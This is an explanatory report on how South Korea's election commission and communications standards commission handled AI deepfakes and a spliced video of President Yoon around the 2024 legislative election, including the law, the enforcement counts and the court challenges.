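# The Korea Communications Standards Commission and election deepfakes in South Korea's April 2024 legislative election

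## Who could have AI-made election content taken down, and under what rules?

South Korea elected all 300 members of its 22nd National Assembly on 10 April 2024. The opposition Democratic Party won 175 seats and President Yoon Suk Yeol's People Power Party won 108, according to International IDEA's *Korea, Republic of*. It was the first national vote held under a criminal ban on campaigning with deepfakes. Korean election law defines these as virtual sounds, images or videos that are made with artificial intelligence (AI) or similar technology and are hard to tell from reality.

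Two public bodies could have AI-made election content taken down. The National Election Commission (NEC) enforced the election-law ban on deepfakes. The Korea Communications Standards Commission (KCSC) reviewed all kinds of online content under general communications law and could act whether or not a post broke election law.

### The two commissions

The NEC is a constitutional body with nine members. Under Article 114 of the Constitution, the president appoints three, the National Assembly elects three and the Chief Justice of the Supreme Court names three. Members have guaranteed tenure and may not join a political party. Local election commissions exercise many of the same powers in each province and city. The NEC can demand the removal of an online post only if the post violates the Public Official Election Act.

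The KCSC dates from 2008 and also had nine members. The president appointed all of them, including six nominated by the National Assembly. It reviewed broadcasts and online content, which ranged from material praising North Korea to a foreign website offering advice on abortion. In 2023 it reported 220,403 blocked sites and pages. Its review rules went beyond what statutes make illegal, and one clause, the social disorder ground, covered content likely to seriously harm social order. Critics had long complained that such standards were vague and that political appointments influenced its decisions.

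Two specialised committees handled election coverage by the media under the *Public Official Election Act* (Korea Legislation Research Institute, English version, 2022). The Election Broadcast Deliberation Commission, which works under the KCSC's rules, checks whether election broadcasts are impartial and decides on sanctions against broadcasters. The Internet Election News Deliberation Commission, which the NEC sets up, does the same for online news outlets and can order them to publish corrections. The NEC nominates a member of the broadcast committee, and the KCSC nominates a member of the online one. Neither committee deals with ordinary users' posts on YouTube or TikTok.

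### How the ban came about

In the 2022 presidential race, Yoon's campaign published videos of "AI Yoon Seok-yeol", a synthetic version of the candidate. According to the legal newspaper 한국법률일보, the NEC's guidance for that year's elections allowed campaigners to use deepfakes if they labeled them as such and kept them free of falsehood and slander.

Legislators took up stricter rules in late 2023. On 24 November, a subcommittee of the National Assembly's Special Committee on Political Reform failed to agree on whether to block AI campaigning at all, and there was talk of dropping the bill. On 4 December, it unanimously agreed on a compromise. According to Asia Business Daily's *'Deepfake Election Campaign' Ban Law Passes Subcommittee of Political Reform Special Committee*, nobody, including candidates, could campaign with deepfakes in the last 90 days before a vote. At other times deepfakes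 would stay legal if they carried a label, which in effect kept the NEC's labelling rule for most of the year.

Kim Young-bae, the Democratic Party member who chaired the subcommittee, said the 90-day cut-off matched one that election law already used for politicians' reporting meetings. He also cited California's 60-day ban and Texas's 30-day ban. These precedents are weaker than they sound because both laws have limits that the Korean ban lacks. The Texas law covers only videos made with intent to deceive, and the Californian one exempted media that carried a disclosure.

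The full committee passed the bill the next day. It would ban deepfakes like "AI Yoon" at the coming election, according to Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, Deepfakes Like 'AI Yoon Seok-yeol' Banned*. The full Assembly passed the bill on 20 December.

The ban took effect on 29 January 2024, although the first news reports gave the date as 11 January, 90 days before the 10 April election. The amendment was to take effect one month after promulgation, and the list of amending laws from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2024) points to 28 December as the date of the Act. An election official confirmed in Asia Business Daily's *Election Year, Deepfake Targeting Swing Voters* that the ban should in principle have applied from 11 January, but a supplementary provision set the date at 29 January. It therefore covered 73 days, counting both 29 January and polling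 day. For the 18 days before 29 January, the authorities had only older provisions, chiefly the crime of publishing false statements.

### What Article 82-8 prohibits

The ban is in Article 82-8 of the Public Official Election Act. Its first paragraph, as the reporter 김 quoted it in Korean in April 2025, applies to everyone, and a prosecutor would have to show each of its several elements.

The purpose must be election campaigning. Kim Young-bae said the NEC would use its existing test for that term. The Supreme Court restated its own version in December 2025, in *2023두39601 정보 삭제 요청 처분 취소* (2025). Campaigning means active and planned conduct that objectively shows an aim of getting a particular candidate elected or defeated in a particular election. The conduct is judged by the outward act rather than the person's private intention. The court applied this to three posts from the 2020 legislative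 campaign. One met the test because it urged readers to vote for right-wing parties, saying a victory of the left might be the end of the country. Another, which attacked journalists for singling out two women among the many candidates with criminal records, failed because it neither supported the two women nor opposed their rivals. On this reading, mockery of a politician who is not standing may not be campaigning unless it is plainly aimed at a candidate.

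The Korean text refers to AI technology "and the like" (등), so it is slightly wider than English versions that mention only AI. The product must be a virtual sound, image or video that is hard to distinguish from reality. That wording excludes an obvious cartoon. It also seems to exclude real footage that has only been cut and rearranged, because the images and sounds are not virtual. The NEC has since read the realism requirement broadly. In April 2025, before that year's presidential election, the NEC and the internet companies' self-regulatory body told portal operators that any possibility of misleading voters was enough for a violation, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*.

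The rules cover producing, editing, distributing, screening and posting, so someone who shares another person's deepfake for campaign purposes is as liable as its maker. They also cover flattering material. One of the NEC's examples for the 2025 presidential election was a voter who clones a favoured candidate's voice and posts the result with a message of support.

Under Article 255(5), using a campaign deepfake within the 90 days before an election carries a penalty of up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won. Outside that period, a campaign deepfake is lawful if it carries a notice that the content is virtual. Omitting the notice can bring a fine of up to 10 million won, according to Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, 'Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns'*. The amendment also added heavier penalties for false statements in unlabelled deepfakes.

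Cases under these surrounding rules were slow to come. In December 2025, the NEC announced the first fines for a missing label, 5 million won each for two people (MLex, 2025). The first case the authorities referred for prosecution under the heavier false-statement provision ended in a conviction only a year later. The Ulsan District Court fined a would-be candidate 2 million won for a video that showed the candidate on the cover of *Time* magazine (이, 2026, *“타임 표지에 예비후보 얼굴 합성했다가”…딥페이크 선거운동 첫 고발, 유죄 판결*).

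### Deletion requests and correction requests

Each commission had its own procedure for having posts taken down. Voters might notice a post disappearing, though most would never encounter the criminal penalty.

The NEC uses deletion requests under Article 82-4 of the Act. An election commission that finds a post in breach of the Act asks the site's operator to delete it, or asks a service provider to stop carrying it. A candidate can make the same request and turn to the commission if the operator does nothing. Suspected deepfakes must first be confirmed as such. In the 2025 procedure described by 김, staff looked and listened, then ran detection software, then consulted AI experts. The commission decides by itself, without a court order, and the operator must comply without delay. An operator that ignores one request risks an administrative fine, and ignoring repeated requests is an offence.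 The operator and the author of the post each have three days to object to the commission that made the request. The NEC used this power heavily well before the deepfake ban, requesting the removal of more than 86,000 posts ahead of the 2022 presidential election.

A deletion request can also be challenged in court, but the case can take years. The dispute over the three posts from 2020 began two days before that year's vote, when the Daejeon city election commission asked the operator of Womad, an online community for women, to delete them as campaign material that insulted people for their sex. The operator sued and lost in the Daejeon High Court. In December 2025, more than five and a half years after the election, the Supreme Court found that none of the posts had broken the provision and sent the case back. It held that an insult breaks the provision only if its content relates directly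 to a party, a candidate or a candidate's close family and could affect the candidate's election. In *Victory for Free Speech* (2026), Open Net Korea, a digital-rights group that had led the challenge, welcomed the ruling as a check on the NEC. The judgment narrows what commissions may demand in future, but it came too late to restore the posts before the 2020 vote.

The KCSC used correction requests, which asked a platform to delete content or asked Korean internet providers to block access to it. Anyone could complain to the commission, and complaints came from the public, political parties, the police and the intelligence service. Members of the People Power Party filed several before the 2024 election over unfavourable reports about the party or the president. Before the KCSC could issue a request, its members had to find, again without a court, that the content was illegal or broke the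 commission's review rules. Under the social disorder ground, the content did not have to have a campaign purpose, involve a candidate or be made with AI.

Formally, this was a request. Article 73 of the Network Act, the general law on online services, sets a penalty of up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won for defying a follow-up order from a separate regulator, the Korea Communications Commission. A company that refused a request about illegal content risked such an order. Anyone affected could ask the KCSC within 15 days to reconsider, or sue in the administrative courts. Here, too, the content could stay down in the meantime. The abortion-advice site run by the Canadian group Women on Web was still blocked in May 2024, when a court upheld an order from 2021.

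The procedures differ mainly in their legal test. The NEC had to name a provision of election law that a post had broken, and a deepfake had to meet every element of Article 82-8. The KCSC could act against the same post under a general clause about social order. It could therefore have content blocked that the NEC considered lawful, as happened with a video of President Yoon in February 2024. Article 5 of the Act requires public institutions to give priority to an election commission's requests for cooperation, but this duty arises only when a commission asks, and it does not let the NEC veto removals on other grounds.

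### The challenge to the ban

Nam In-soon, the Democratic Party legislator who chaired the special committee, defended the ban by telling Asia Business Daily that spreading false information through realistic synthetic images can distort voters' judgment. The article added that even experts need time to tell whether a recording is genuine, and that voters who see a fake just before polling day cannot take back their votes. Its example was Slovakia, where a fabricated recording of a candidate discussing election rigging spread days before the vote.

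The timing argument is the better defence of a ban that applies whether or not content is true, because it assumes there is no time to check. It is persuasive for the last week of a campaign, but much less so for a video posted 80 days before the vote, and it hardly applies to a clearly labelled one.

Open Net Korea filed a constitutional complaint against Article 82-8 on 1 October 2025. Open Net (2025) argued that the ban applies regardless of whether the content is true, the person shown consented or a label discloses the use of AI. It can therefore cover a reconstruction of a real event that nobody filmed, a candidate's own policy video edited to show better weather, or a voter who uses a virtual persona to campaign anonymously for fear of reprisals. The group also listed satire and parody. That objection is narrower than the others because obvious parody is not hard to tell from reality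 and so falls outside the ban, although satire often relies on looking real at first.

Open Net's other main argument is that the ban is unnecessary. It noted that before the ban existed, the NEC itself had said the crime of publishing false statements could cover deepfakes presenting false facts. If so, Article 82-8 mainly adds punishment for deepfakes that are not false. Defenders can answer that proving a statement false takes longer than identifying a synthetic video. The complaint relies on a line of Constitutional Court decisions under which political speech may be prohibited only as an exception, and any restriction for the sake of fair elections must be the minimum necessary.

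The Constitutional Court does not appear to have ruled on the complaint by early December 2026. On 26 November 2026, however, it applied the principle against excessive restriction to another part of the election law, striking down a former ban on distributing, in the 180 days before a vote, documents that could influence the election. The decision concerned the text before a 2023 amendment and left the current 120-day rule in force (장, 2026, *‘과잉금지 원칙’ 꺼내든 헌재… 정치적 표현의 자유 영역 넓혔다*). It gives Open Net some support on the principle, though a ban on ordinary documents is easier to challenge than one on realistic fabrications.

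Some legislators have wanted to change the law without waiting for the court. According to 김 (2026), in *장철민 국회의원 “AI 활용 선거운동은 허용하되, 허위 딥페이크는 금지*, the Democratic Party's Jang Cheol-min introduced a bill in January 2026 to allow AI in ordinary campaign material and ban only deceptive deepfakes. The bill would also drop the separate labelling duty, which overlapped with a new general law on AI. Three months later, before the June local elections, the interior minister was still warning that campaigning with AI was illegal even if the material was labelled, Asia Business Daily's *Prime Minister Kim* reported.

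## What did the National Election Commission find and have removed?

Between 29 January 2024, when the ban took effect, and 9 April, the day before the vote, the NEC detected 387 deepfake posts. It could ask platforms to remove them, but the published figures don't show how many the platforms removed. The NEC filed its first criminal complaint over deepfake campaigning in May 2025.

### The search in early 2024

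On 19 February 2024 the NEC announced a task force against deceptive AI-generated content, The Korea Herald reported. The NEC's first results, given in the same release, were 129 deepfakes found between 29 January and 16 February, all of which it considered illegal. Local commissions also searched, and a photograph in The Korea Times' *April 10 elections under threat from AI deepfake manipulation* shows Daegu branch staff checking online posts on 8 February.

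Press reports from that month give no headcount for the operation. For the June 2025 presidential election, the NEC had about 500 monitors, including support teams in all 17 provinces and metropolitan cities, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Eradicating Deepfake in Presidential Election... National Election Commission Deploys Large-scale Surveillance Personnel*.

An NEC official described the 2024 checks only in general terms. Staff reviewed a post, investigated it and acted if it was illegal, without relying on any one company's software, according to The Korea Times' *Deepfakes swirl in Korea ahead of general elections* (2024). From early March, the police had their own detection program, which they had trained on 5.2 million pieces of data from about 5,400 Koreans. It was right about 80% of the time, and the police planned to use its results to guide investigations, not as direct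 evidence, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfakes proliferate across Asia during busy election year*.

Such software can help with only part of the legal test. Even if it correctly identifies a clip as synthetic, someone still has to decide whether the clip could pass for real and whether the person who posted it was campaigning.

The fullest account of the daily work comes from the local elections of June 2026. AFP's *AI disinfo tests South Korean laws ahead of local elections* describes 19 monitors at NEC headquarters clicking through Instagram, YouTube, chatrooms and politicians' fan clubs. When they found a suspicious video, they discussed whether to extract its audio, key frames, faces and background to examine separately. A data analyst mapped where and when fakes had spread, and who had spread them, to help colleagues find the next ones faster. The search was still largely manual,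 even with better software than in 2024, and monitors could see little of what people shared in private group chats on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app.

The 2024 count is therefore a minimum. Kim Myuhng-joo, then a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University, said at the time that people could make convincing fakes much faster than the NEC could verify them. A Chosun Daily editorial, which Biometric Update summarised, argued that the NEC's monitoring was too weak to catch many of them. Neither estimated how many the NEC missed.

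Few examples from the campaign became public. The Korea Times described a YouTube video in which Han Dong-hoon, the interim leader of the People Power Party, appeared to liken liberals to gangsters at a press conference. DW's *South Korea battling deepfakes ahead of key election* (2024) mentioned a video, viewed hundreds of thousands of times, of President Yoon giving a toast at the wedding of the singer Lim Young-woong, who is not married. Neither report links its example to the NEC's count, and the wedding video seems unlikely to qualify as campaigning because it promotes no candidate. The best-known clip of the campaign, the video of Yoon that the KCSC blocked, should not be in the count either, because the NEC did not consider it a breach of election law. Without a list of the posts, outsiders cannot tell how many of the 387 were serious attempts to deceive voters and how many were jokes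 that looked too realistic.

### What the counts measure

| Election | Period | Count | What the sources say it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024, legislative | 29 January to 16 February | 129 | Posts detected and judged illegal |
| April 2024, legislative | 29 January to 9 April | 387 | Posts detected |
| April 2024, legislative | Whole election | 388 | Illegal material detected |
| June 2025, presidential | Whole election | 10,510 | Illegal material detected, or deletion requests |
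| June 2026, local | Up to 20 May | 8,832 | Deletion requests |
| June 2026, local | Up to 27 May | 10,319 | Deletion requests |

*Over 10,000 ‘AI·deepfake illegal election materials’ proliferated during the presidential election* (Ahn, 2026) cites the interior ministry for the figure of 388. The extra post may date from polling day, when the ban still applied but the count of 387 had stopped. NEC data released in 2026 also support the higher number. They list 10,898 deepfakes for the national elections from 2022 to 2025, which is the sum of 388 and 10,510.

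Sources differ on what the early figure of 129 covers. International IDEA starts the count on 19 January, ten days before the ban began, and includes other kinds of disinformation. The Korean news reports of the announcement refer only to deepfakes and start the count on 29 January.

Sources also disagree about what the 2025 figure measures. The interior ministry presented 10,510 as the amount of illegal material detected, whereas The Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations* called it the number of deletion requests. The two numbers would be the same if the NEC requests deletion of practically every post it classes as an illegal deepfake, which it probably does. In that case, the 2024 figure would also be a fair guide to the number of requests, though not to the number of posts removed.

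The NEC found deepfakes more slowly as the 2024 vote approached. It averaged nearly seven a day up to 16 February and just under five a day over the following 53 days. The first weeks may have included a backlog of older posts, or publicity about the ban may have deterred some people. The NEC's figures contain no sign of a surge in deepfakes in the last weeks of the campaign.

### Why the numbers rose after 2024

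The count for the 2025 presidential election was 27 times the 2024 count. Deepfakes had become easier to make. In February 2024 Kim Myuhng-joo said that a deepfake video was still a bit complicated to make, while a still image took about ten minutes with a mobile app. By April 2025 anyone could make a realistic campaign-style video in under two minutes with public tools, according to *Deepfakes cast shadow over South Korea's presidential election* (Choi, 2025). One clip from that spring, in which Yoon appeared to pull a wig off Han Dong-hoon's head, had nearly 1.4 million views.

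The NEC was also searching more closely, with 500 monitors, and it told internet companies that any possibility of misleading voters was enough for a violation. A stricter standard raises the count even if people post the same material. But closer monitoring seems unlikely to explain the whole increase, because the NEC would have had to miss about 96% of comparable posts in 2024. Reporters covering the 2024 campaign also still used an example from 2022, a fake video of Yoon endorsing a candidate for head of Namhae County, which would be odd if thousands of newer ones had been circulating.

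Better detection software probably explains less. In April 2025 the NEC adopted Aegis, a program from the National Forensic Service and the Korea Electronics Technology Institute. Its developers designed it to recognise images from diffusion models, which start with noise and remove it step by step. Older detectors often miss these images because the images lack the distortions that earlier generators left. However, staff ran Aegis only on videos they could not judge by watching and listening, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's election watchdog introduces AI solution to detect deepfake videos* (2025). Aegis could confirm a difficult case only after people had found the post.

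By 2026, officials said their detection programs were about 92% accurate. The figure for the police tool of 2024 was 12 percentage points lower, but the difference does not establish an improvement because the two figures may come from tests on different material. A single accuracy figure also does not distinguish missed fakes from false alarms. If a program wrongly flagged 8% of genuine videos, human experts would have to catch 80 mistakes for every 1,000 genuine videos it checked.

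Repetition also inflates the numbers. The NEC counts posts, so one person who uploads the same image to dozens of message boards can add dozens of cases.

The local elections of June 2026 offer a rough check on these explanations. The NEC set up a team of 440 in December 2025, somewhat smaller than the previous spring's. Between 20 and 27 May it made about 212 deletion requests a day, which brought the total to within a day's requests of the 10,510 made in 2025, a week before the vote on 3 June. Local elections attract less national attention than a presidential race, so the high count suggests that the 2025 jump was not due only to one unusual contest. The monitoring period was longer in 2026, which makes the totals harder to compare. Even so, wider use of AI looks like the main cause of the rise since 2024, with closer monitoring and a stricter standard adding an unknown share.

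### Complaints, fines and warnings

Choi reported that a year after the 2024 election, nobody had been indicted under the new provision. The NEC filed its first complaint over deepfake campaigning on 29 May 2025, five days before the presidential vote. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering*, the NEC accused three YouTube channel operators. The allegations included 35 posts on online message boards with images of candidates in prison uniforms, and ten YouTube videos in which AI-generated newsreaders promoted or attacked candidates.

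Later reports described other cases as "firsts", each under a different rule. MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) used the term for the two fines over missing labels that a local commission in North Gyeongsang Province imposed in December 2025. The labelling rule applied instead of the ban because the material concerned the June 2026 local elections, which were more than 90 days away.

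On 9 February 2026, the NEC filed a complaint over the fake *Time* magazine video in Ulsan. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026) called this the first report to the police since the deepfake provisions became law. The May 2025 complaint came earlier, so that is true only of the separate offence of spreading false information with a deepfake. The 90-day ban did not begin until 5 March, so it could not have applied. The OECD's *First Legal Action in South Korea Against Deepfake Election Misinformation* (2026) limits the claim to that offence, describing the candidate as the first person reported to police over a deepfake video containing false information.

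Sanctions remained rare even when deepfakes were common. By 20 May 2026, the NEC had made 8,832 deletion requests, issued 32 warnings, filed two complaints and requested one investigation, which is about one warning, complaint or investigation request for every 250 deletion requests. The police, who also act on complaints from others, had 51 suspects in 32 deepfake cases by polling day, according to The Asia Business Daily's *From Deepfakes to Assault*. Sixteen of the cases involved video, 15 involved images and one involved a voice. Most suspects in election cases of all kinds were still under investigation at that point, so the number of suspects does not indicate how many people the courts would punish.

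### Posts that stayed online

The NEC cannot delete posts itself and depends on platforms to do so. In February 2026 Jung Heeyong, a People Power Party legislator, released NEC data on how platforms had responded. The Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Jung Heeyong* reported that the commission had found 251,379 illegal posts of all kinds over the presidential and local elections of 2022, the legislative election of 2024 and the presidential election of 2025. 11,105 of them (4.4%) were still online.

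About three-quarters of the remaining posts were on Facebook and Instagram. The article gave non-deletion rates of 10.3% for X, 9.5% for Facebook and Instagram and 7% for YouTube, although the rates calculated from its counts are slightly higher.

The overall removal rate is high, but it is weak evidence about the removal of deepfakes, because the data do not include a separate rate for them. Deepfakes made up only 4.3% of the violations, while some 70% involved the publication of opinion polls. The NEC found fewer than 4,000 violations of any kind on YouTube and TikTok together, so at least 6,900 of the 10,898 deepfakes must have been on other sites. The low number on TikTok may reflect where the monitors looked, since in April 2025 Choi described the platform as saturated with deepfake clips.

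Speed matters more than the final removal rate. Korean platforms took an average of 3.5 days to delete a post, and overseas platforms took 13.6 days. Jeon Chang-bae, who chairs the International Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association in Seoul, told The Korea Times that the worst case would be a defamatory deepfake that appeared the day before an election and reached millions of people. At either average speed, such a deepfake would still be online when voting ended. Deletion requests are more useful against material that circulates for weeks, which journalists and opponents also have time to rebut.

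### The legal ground for a request

Quick removal is a benefit only if the post was illegal, and the three Womad posts from 2020 were not. The Daejeon High Court had upheld the request to delete them on a loose reading of Article 110(2), which covers campaign insults based on home region as well as sex. Under that reading, an insult was covered if someone made it because they supported or opposed a candidate. The 대법원 (Supreme Court) rejected this reading in December 2025 and required a direct link.

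One of the three posts used slurs against Korean men to condemn an unidentified man who had thrown a stone at a party member helping with a candidate's campaign. The High Court treated this as an illegal campaign insult, but the Supreme Court read it as anger about a crime against a woman. It noted that the slurs were aimed at the attacker, who had no direct link to any party or candidate.

The ruling applies most directly to requests to remove insults based on region or sex, which account for 3,145 of the violations in Jung's data, or 1.3%. The NEC found all of these posts before the judgment. If its staff applied the High Court's looser test, some of their requests also lacked a legal basis.

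Requests to remove deepfakes rest on a different article, and the judgment does not change the ban on them. It confirms that a removal request is unlawful if the post breaks no provision, and its objective test of campaigning could also matter for deepfakes. An NEC official told Korea JoongAng Daily that people often ask why the commission interferes with posts they made purely as fans. Under that test, a fan's private motive is no defence, but a flattering AI portrait that does not refer to an election might not count as campaigning.

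In 2026, the monitors found an AI-made K-pop song that praised one politician and mocked rivals. It is easy to argue that the song had a campaign purpose, but less clear whether it was "hard to distinguish from reality." Listeners might well mistake the voice for a human singer's, but the song would not make them believe in an event that never happened. The answer depends on whether the law's test applies to the sound itself or to what voters believe after hearing it.

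Kim Myuhng-joo, who now directs the Korea AI Safety Institute, defends strict rules by saying that the public wants them. In a 2025 survey cited by AFP, nearly 80% of South Koreans supported stronger efforts to detect and punish AI-generated election content. Public support is a reason to have a ban, but it doesn't determine which posts the ban covers. Park Myoung-ho, a political scientist at Dongguk University, expects clearer standards to emerge as enforcement cases and court rulings accumulate over several elections. That could take a long time, because nearly all cases end with a deletion request, and a court will rule on one only if someone sues over a deleted post.

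## What did the Korea Communications Standards Commission block, and was it a deepfake?

On 23 February 2024 the KCSC decided to ask social media companies to remove a 46-second video of President Yoon. It was a spliced video, not a deepfake. Its maker had cut up and rejoined recordings of Yoon from the 2022 presidential campaign so that he seemed to confess to ruining the country. The NEC saw no breach of election law, but the KCSC acted on the social disorder ground.

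### From TikTok to an emergency meeting

An anonymous user posted the video on TikTok, Instagram and Facebook under a title labeling it fictional. The Nation's *Fake compilation video featuring President Yoon goes viral* (2024), a reprint from The Korea Herald, translates the title as "President Yoon's Fictionalized Sincere Confession Speech". Other English reports use "virtual" instead of "fictionalized". In the video, Yoon calls the government "incompetent and corrupt" and admits making the people suffer by clinging to an ideology beyond common sense.

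People had been sharing the clip for months before the authorities acted, according to South China Morning Post's *South Korea's Yoon accused of using 'fake news' crackdown to gag dissent*, and many copies omitted its full title. Legislators and journalists began to speculate that it was a deepfake. The People Power Party complained to the police in February.

The Seoul Metropolitan Police Agency then asked the KCSC in writing to have the video deleted and blocked. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Request KCSC to Block Fake Video of President Yoon*, the police had found it on accounts on all three platforms. They based the request on the Network Act, the KCSC's own review rules and the act that governs the Korea Communications Commission. They did not cite election law, although they were looking into a possible election offence at the time.

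Reports differ on the letter's date. The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office* gives 21 February, while the Yonhap report in The Korea Times, *Yoon's office warns of strong response to fabricated video of president*, dates the police request to Thursday, 22 February. The police may well have sent the letter on the 21st, with the press learning of it a day later.

A KCSC subcommittee under the commission's chair, Ryu Hee-rim, held an emergency meeting on Friday, 23 February, and voted unanimously to grant the request. News reports did not give the number of posts, and they did not list the members present, so it is hard to tell whether the vote crossed party lines. The only available measure of the decision's reach is Open Net's statement that the KCSC asked 11 platform operators to remove the video. The police letter listed three sites, so the higher number suggests that copies had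 spread further or that the commission wanted to prevent that.

The same day, Kim Soo-kyung, a spokesperson for the president's office, criticised news outlets for calling the video satire or treating it as acceptable because its title said it was fictional. Kim promised a strong response to similar videos and asked the whole of society to help stop them spreading before the April election.

### Why "deepfake" was the wrong word

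DeepBrain AI, the Korean start-up that had created "AI Yoon" during the 2022 presidential race, analysed the clip and concluded that it was spliced from speeches Yoon gave as a candidate, The Asia Business Daily reported. Splicing only selects and orders parts of real recordings, whereas deepfake software learns a person's face or voice from recordings and generates new images or sounds.

The company did not explain its method in the report, but it was familiar with synthetic video of Yoon, and its best-known work had been for Yoon's side. When the Seoul police closed their investigation in November 2024, they also described the video as clips of campaign speeches joined together. The pictures and the voice were real, but sources disagree about where the footage came from. Yonhap traced it to a television debate in February 2022, while The Korea Herald and South China Morning Post, like DeepBrain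 AI, said it came from a speech.

The Asia Business Daily's *War Against Deepfakes... US Biden and Trump Also* still called the clip a deepfake after the correction, while also describing it as a spliced video. It reported that the KCSC had judged the clip the first deepfake content in the country that could cause unrest by exploiting the president. An earlier article in the same newspaper said the commission regarded it only as the first fake video of Yoon before this general election. The earlier wording is easier to believe, because the KCSC's stated reason for its decision did not depend on AI. On the day of the vote, the Korea Communications Commission, a separate regulator, also met with Google, Meta, Naver and Kakao to discuss deepfakes, which must have strengthened the association.

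The difference was decisive under election law because Article 82-8 covers only virtual sounds and images. The NEC said it was hard to regard the clip as a fake or deepfake video related to the general election campaign, and that it did not violate the Public Official Election Act. The NEC's reference to the campaign suggests that the technology was not the only obstacle to applying the article. Yoon was not a candidate in April 2024, and the quoted passages did not ask people to vote for or against anyone. Even a version made entirely with AI might therefore have been lawful.

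### How the KCSC could block it anyway

The KCSC based its decision on the social disorder clause, Article 8 of its review rules for online content, according to Open Net Korea (2024). It reasoned that the clip was "likely to mislead the public" into thinking Yoon had really made the remarks, and could therefore cause serious social confusion.

The commission's reported explanation does little to connect the first half of that reasoning, about deception, with the second, about disorder. Many false posts mislead people without threatening public order. To satisfy the clause, the KCSC had to believe that viewers would take the confession as genuine and that serious harm would follow. News reports of the decision describe no such harm, such as a panic, protest or bank run, and no viewer who had believed the confession. The commission was predicting a risk, which the clause allows.

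The timing does not help the commission's case. An emergency meeting makes sense for a video that appears suddenly and spreads overnight, but this one had been circulating for months. The election was also almost seven weeks away, which left plenty of time for a denial. However, the video was spreading quickly by late February, and the commission could argue that the danger came from the new copies.

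Open Net Korea also questioned whether platforms had to obey. In *Eight Civil Society Organizations of Article 21 Net engage in online action* (2024), it and seven other groups urged the 11 operators to refuse, arguing that the social disorder clause was too vague to have a solid basis in law. The argument has some force, because the threat behind a correction request is clearest when the content is illegal. Neither commission had found that the video broke election law, and no court had found it defamatory. A foreign company with business in South Korea might still have thought that one short clip was not worth a dispute with the regulator.

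### Deception or satire?

Even if the original video's title marked it as fictional, Kim Soo-kyung of the president's office said, people were widely circulating edited versions without the mark. The South China Morning Post's account supports this. Spliced videos are also harder to expose in one respect, because the face and voice are genuine and software that looks for traces of AI generation has nothing to find. Someone who came across an unlabelled copy while scrolling could judge it only by the words.

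The words still strongly suggested that the speech was not real, because a president is unlikely to announce on television that he has ruined the country. Open Net argued that a reasonable person would not have taken the speech as fact, and the reaction to the unlabelled copies partly supports this. The legislators and journalists who were unaware of the title correctly doubted that the speech was real, although they wrongly suspected a deepfake. Others may have believed it, and nobody seems to have measured how many did.

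The copies without a title are the best argument for the block, but they do not justify removing the original. The KCSC could in principle have treated an upload that was labelled as fiction differently from one that hid that it was fiction. The president's office rejected this distinction because anyone could remove the label from a copy. By that reasoning, no label could protect any parody of a politician, since labels are always easy to remove.

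Critics voiced their objections at the Seoul police headquarters on 27 February. Yoon Chang-hyun, chair of the National Union of Media Workers, pointed out that the president had once called satire a citizen's right. Myung-sook, an activist with the Human Rights Movement Network Breeze, cited a 2011 comment by the UN Human Rights Committee that heads of state are legitimately open to criticism. Oh Byoung-il, head of the digital-rights group Jinbonet, wanted immediate action against deepfake pornography and a serious debate about which election deepfakes to regulate, but called the removal of a simple parody a step backwards.

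Some of the distrust was about the commission itself. According to Freedom House's *South Korea*, a whistleblower reported in December 2023 that Ryu had enlisted relatives and acquaintances to file at least 50 complaints with the KCSC against Newstapa, a news site that had reported on a corruption scandal involving Yoon. Those complaints were part of the basis for an urgent review that ended in fines for broadcasters that had carried Newstapa's reporting. The allegation concerns a different case, and the police openly asked the KCSC to block the video, but the allegation gave critics a reason to doubt that the KCSC would judge mockery of the president neutrally.

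### The police case

Police opened the criminal investigation after a complaint from the ruling party, and looked into possible defamation under the Network Act and a possible violation of election law. On 26 February the Seoul police chief, Cho Ji-ho, said investigators had obtained the ID behind the post and carried out a search and seizure to identify its user, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Launch Forced Investigation into 'SNS President Deepfake Video'*.

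What the police searched is less certain. In March, the Article 21 Net coalition, an alliance of 16 human rights and media groups including Open Net, presented a report in Korean and English. According to the English text, the police raided the creator's home, but the Korean text refers only to a search and seizure directed at the creator. The police were still trying to identify the account holder on 26 February, so the first search was more likely for account records than of a house.

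Neither Cho's reported remarks nor The Korea Herald's article named the provision of election law at issue. Open Net said it was Article 82-8. If so, the police were pursuing a deepfake offence over a video that DeepBrain AI had already found was not a deepfake and the NEC had declared lawful. Son Ji-won, a lawyer at Open Net, suspected that the police had added an alleged violation of the new deepfake ban because the defamation case was weak.

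Son argued that there was no false statement to punish as defamation, because the video expressed opinions about Yoon, stated no facts and was labelled as fiction. That defence is good for the original post but weaker for anyone who knowingly shared a version without the title, because such a post could amount to a factual claim that Yoon had given the speech. The investigation covered both the video's creator and people who had shared it. On 1 April the eight groups reposted the video in protest and offered legal help to anyone under investigation.

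On 8 November 2024, police announced that a week earlier they had referred the video's creator, a man in his 50s, to prosecutors for defamation under the Network Act, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Send Producer of 'Fake Video Splicing President Yoon' to Prosecutors*. The announcement, as reported, included no election charge, which was consistent with the NEC's position in February.

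The newspaper's count of suspects is inconsistent. It describes an investigation of the creator "and 11 others", or 12 people, but accounts for only ten. The police sent five, including the creator, to prosecutors and cleared "the remaining five". A translation error could explain part of the gap, because the usual Korean phrasing for a group of suspects includes the named person in the total. The total would then be 11, with one person still unaccounted for.

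A referral is a police recommendation, and prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. It remains unclear what they decided about the five or whether any stood trial.

### What came down

Accounts of what happened to the video also conflict. The Asia Business Daily reported that it was gone by 23 February, the day of the KCSC's vote. Open Net said on 1 April that Meta's platforms and TikTok had blocked it. Freedom House, whose review ran to the end of May 2024, found it unclear whether the platforms had taken the video down. It cited Meta's public page on content restrictions in South Korea.

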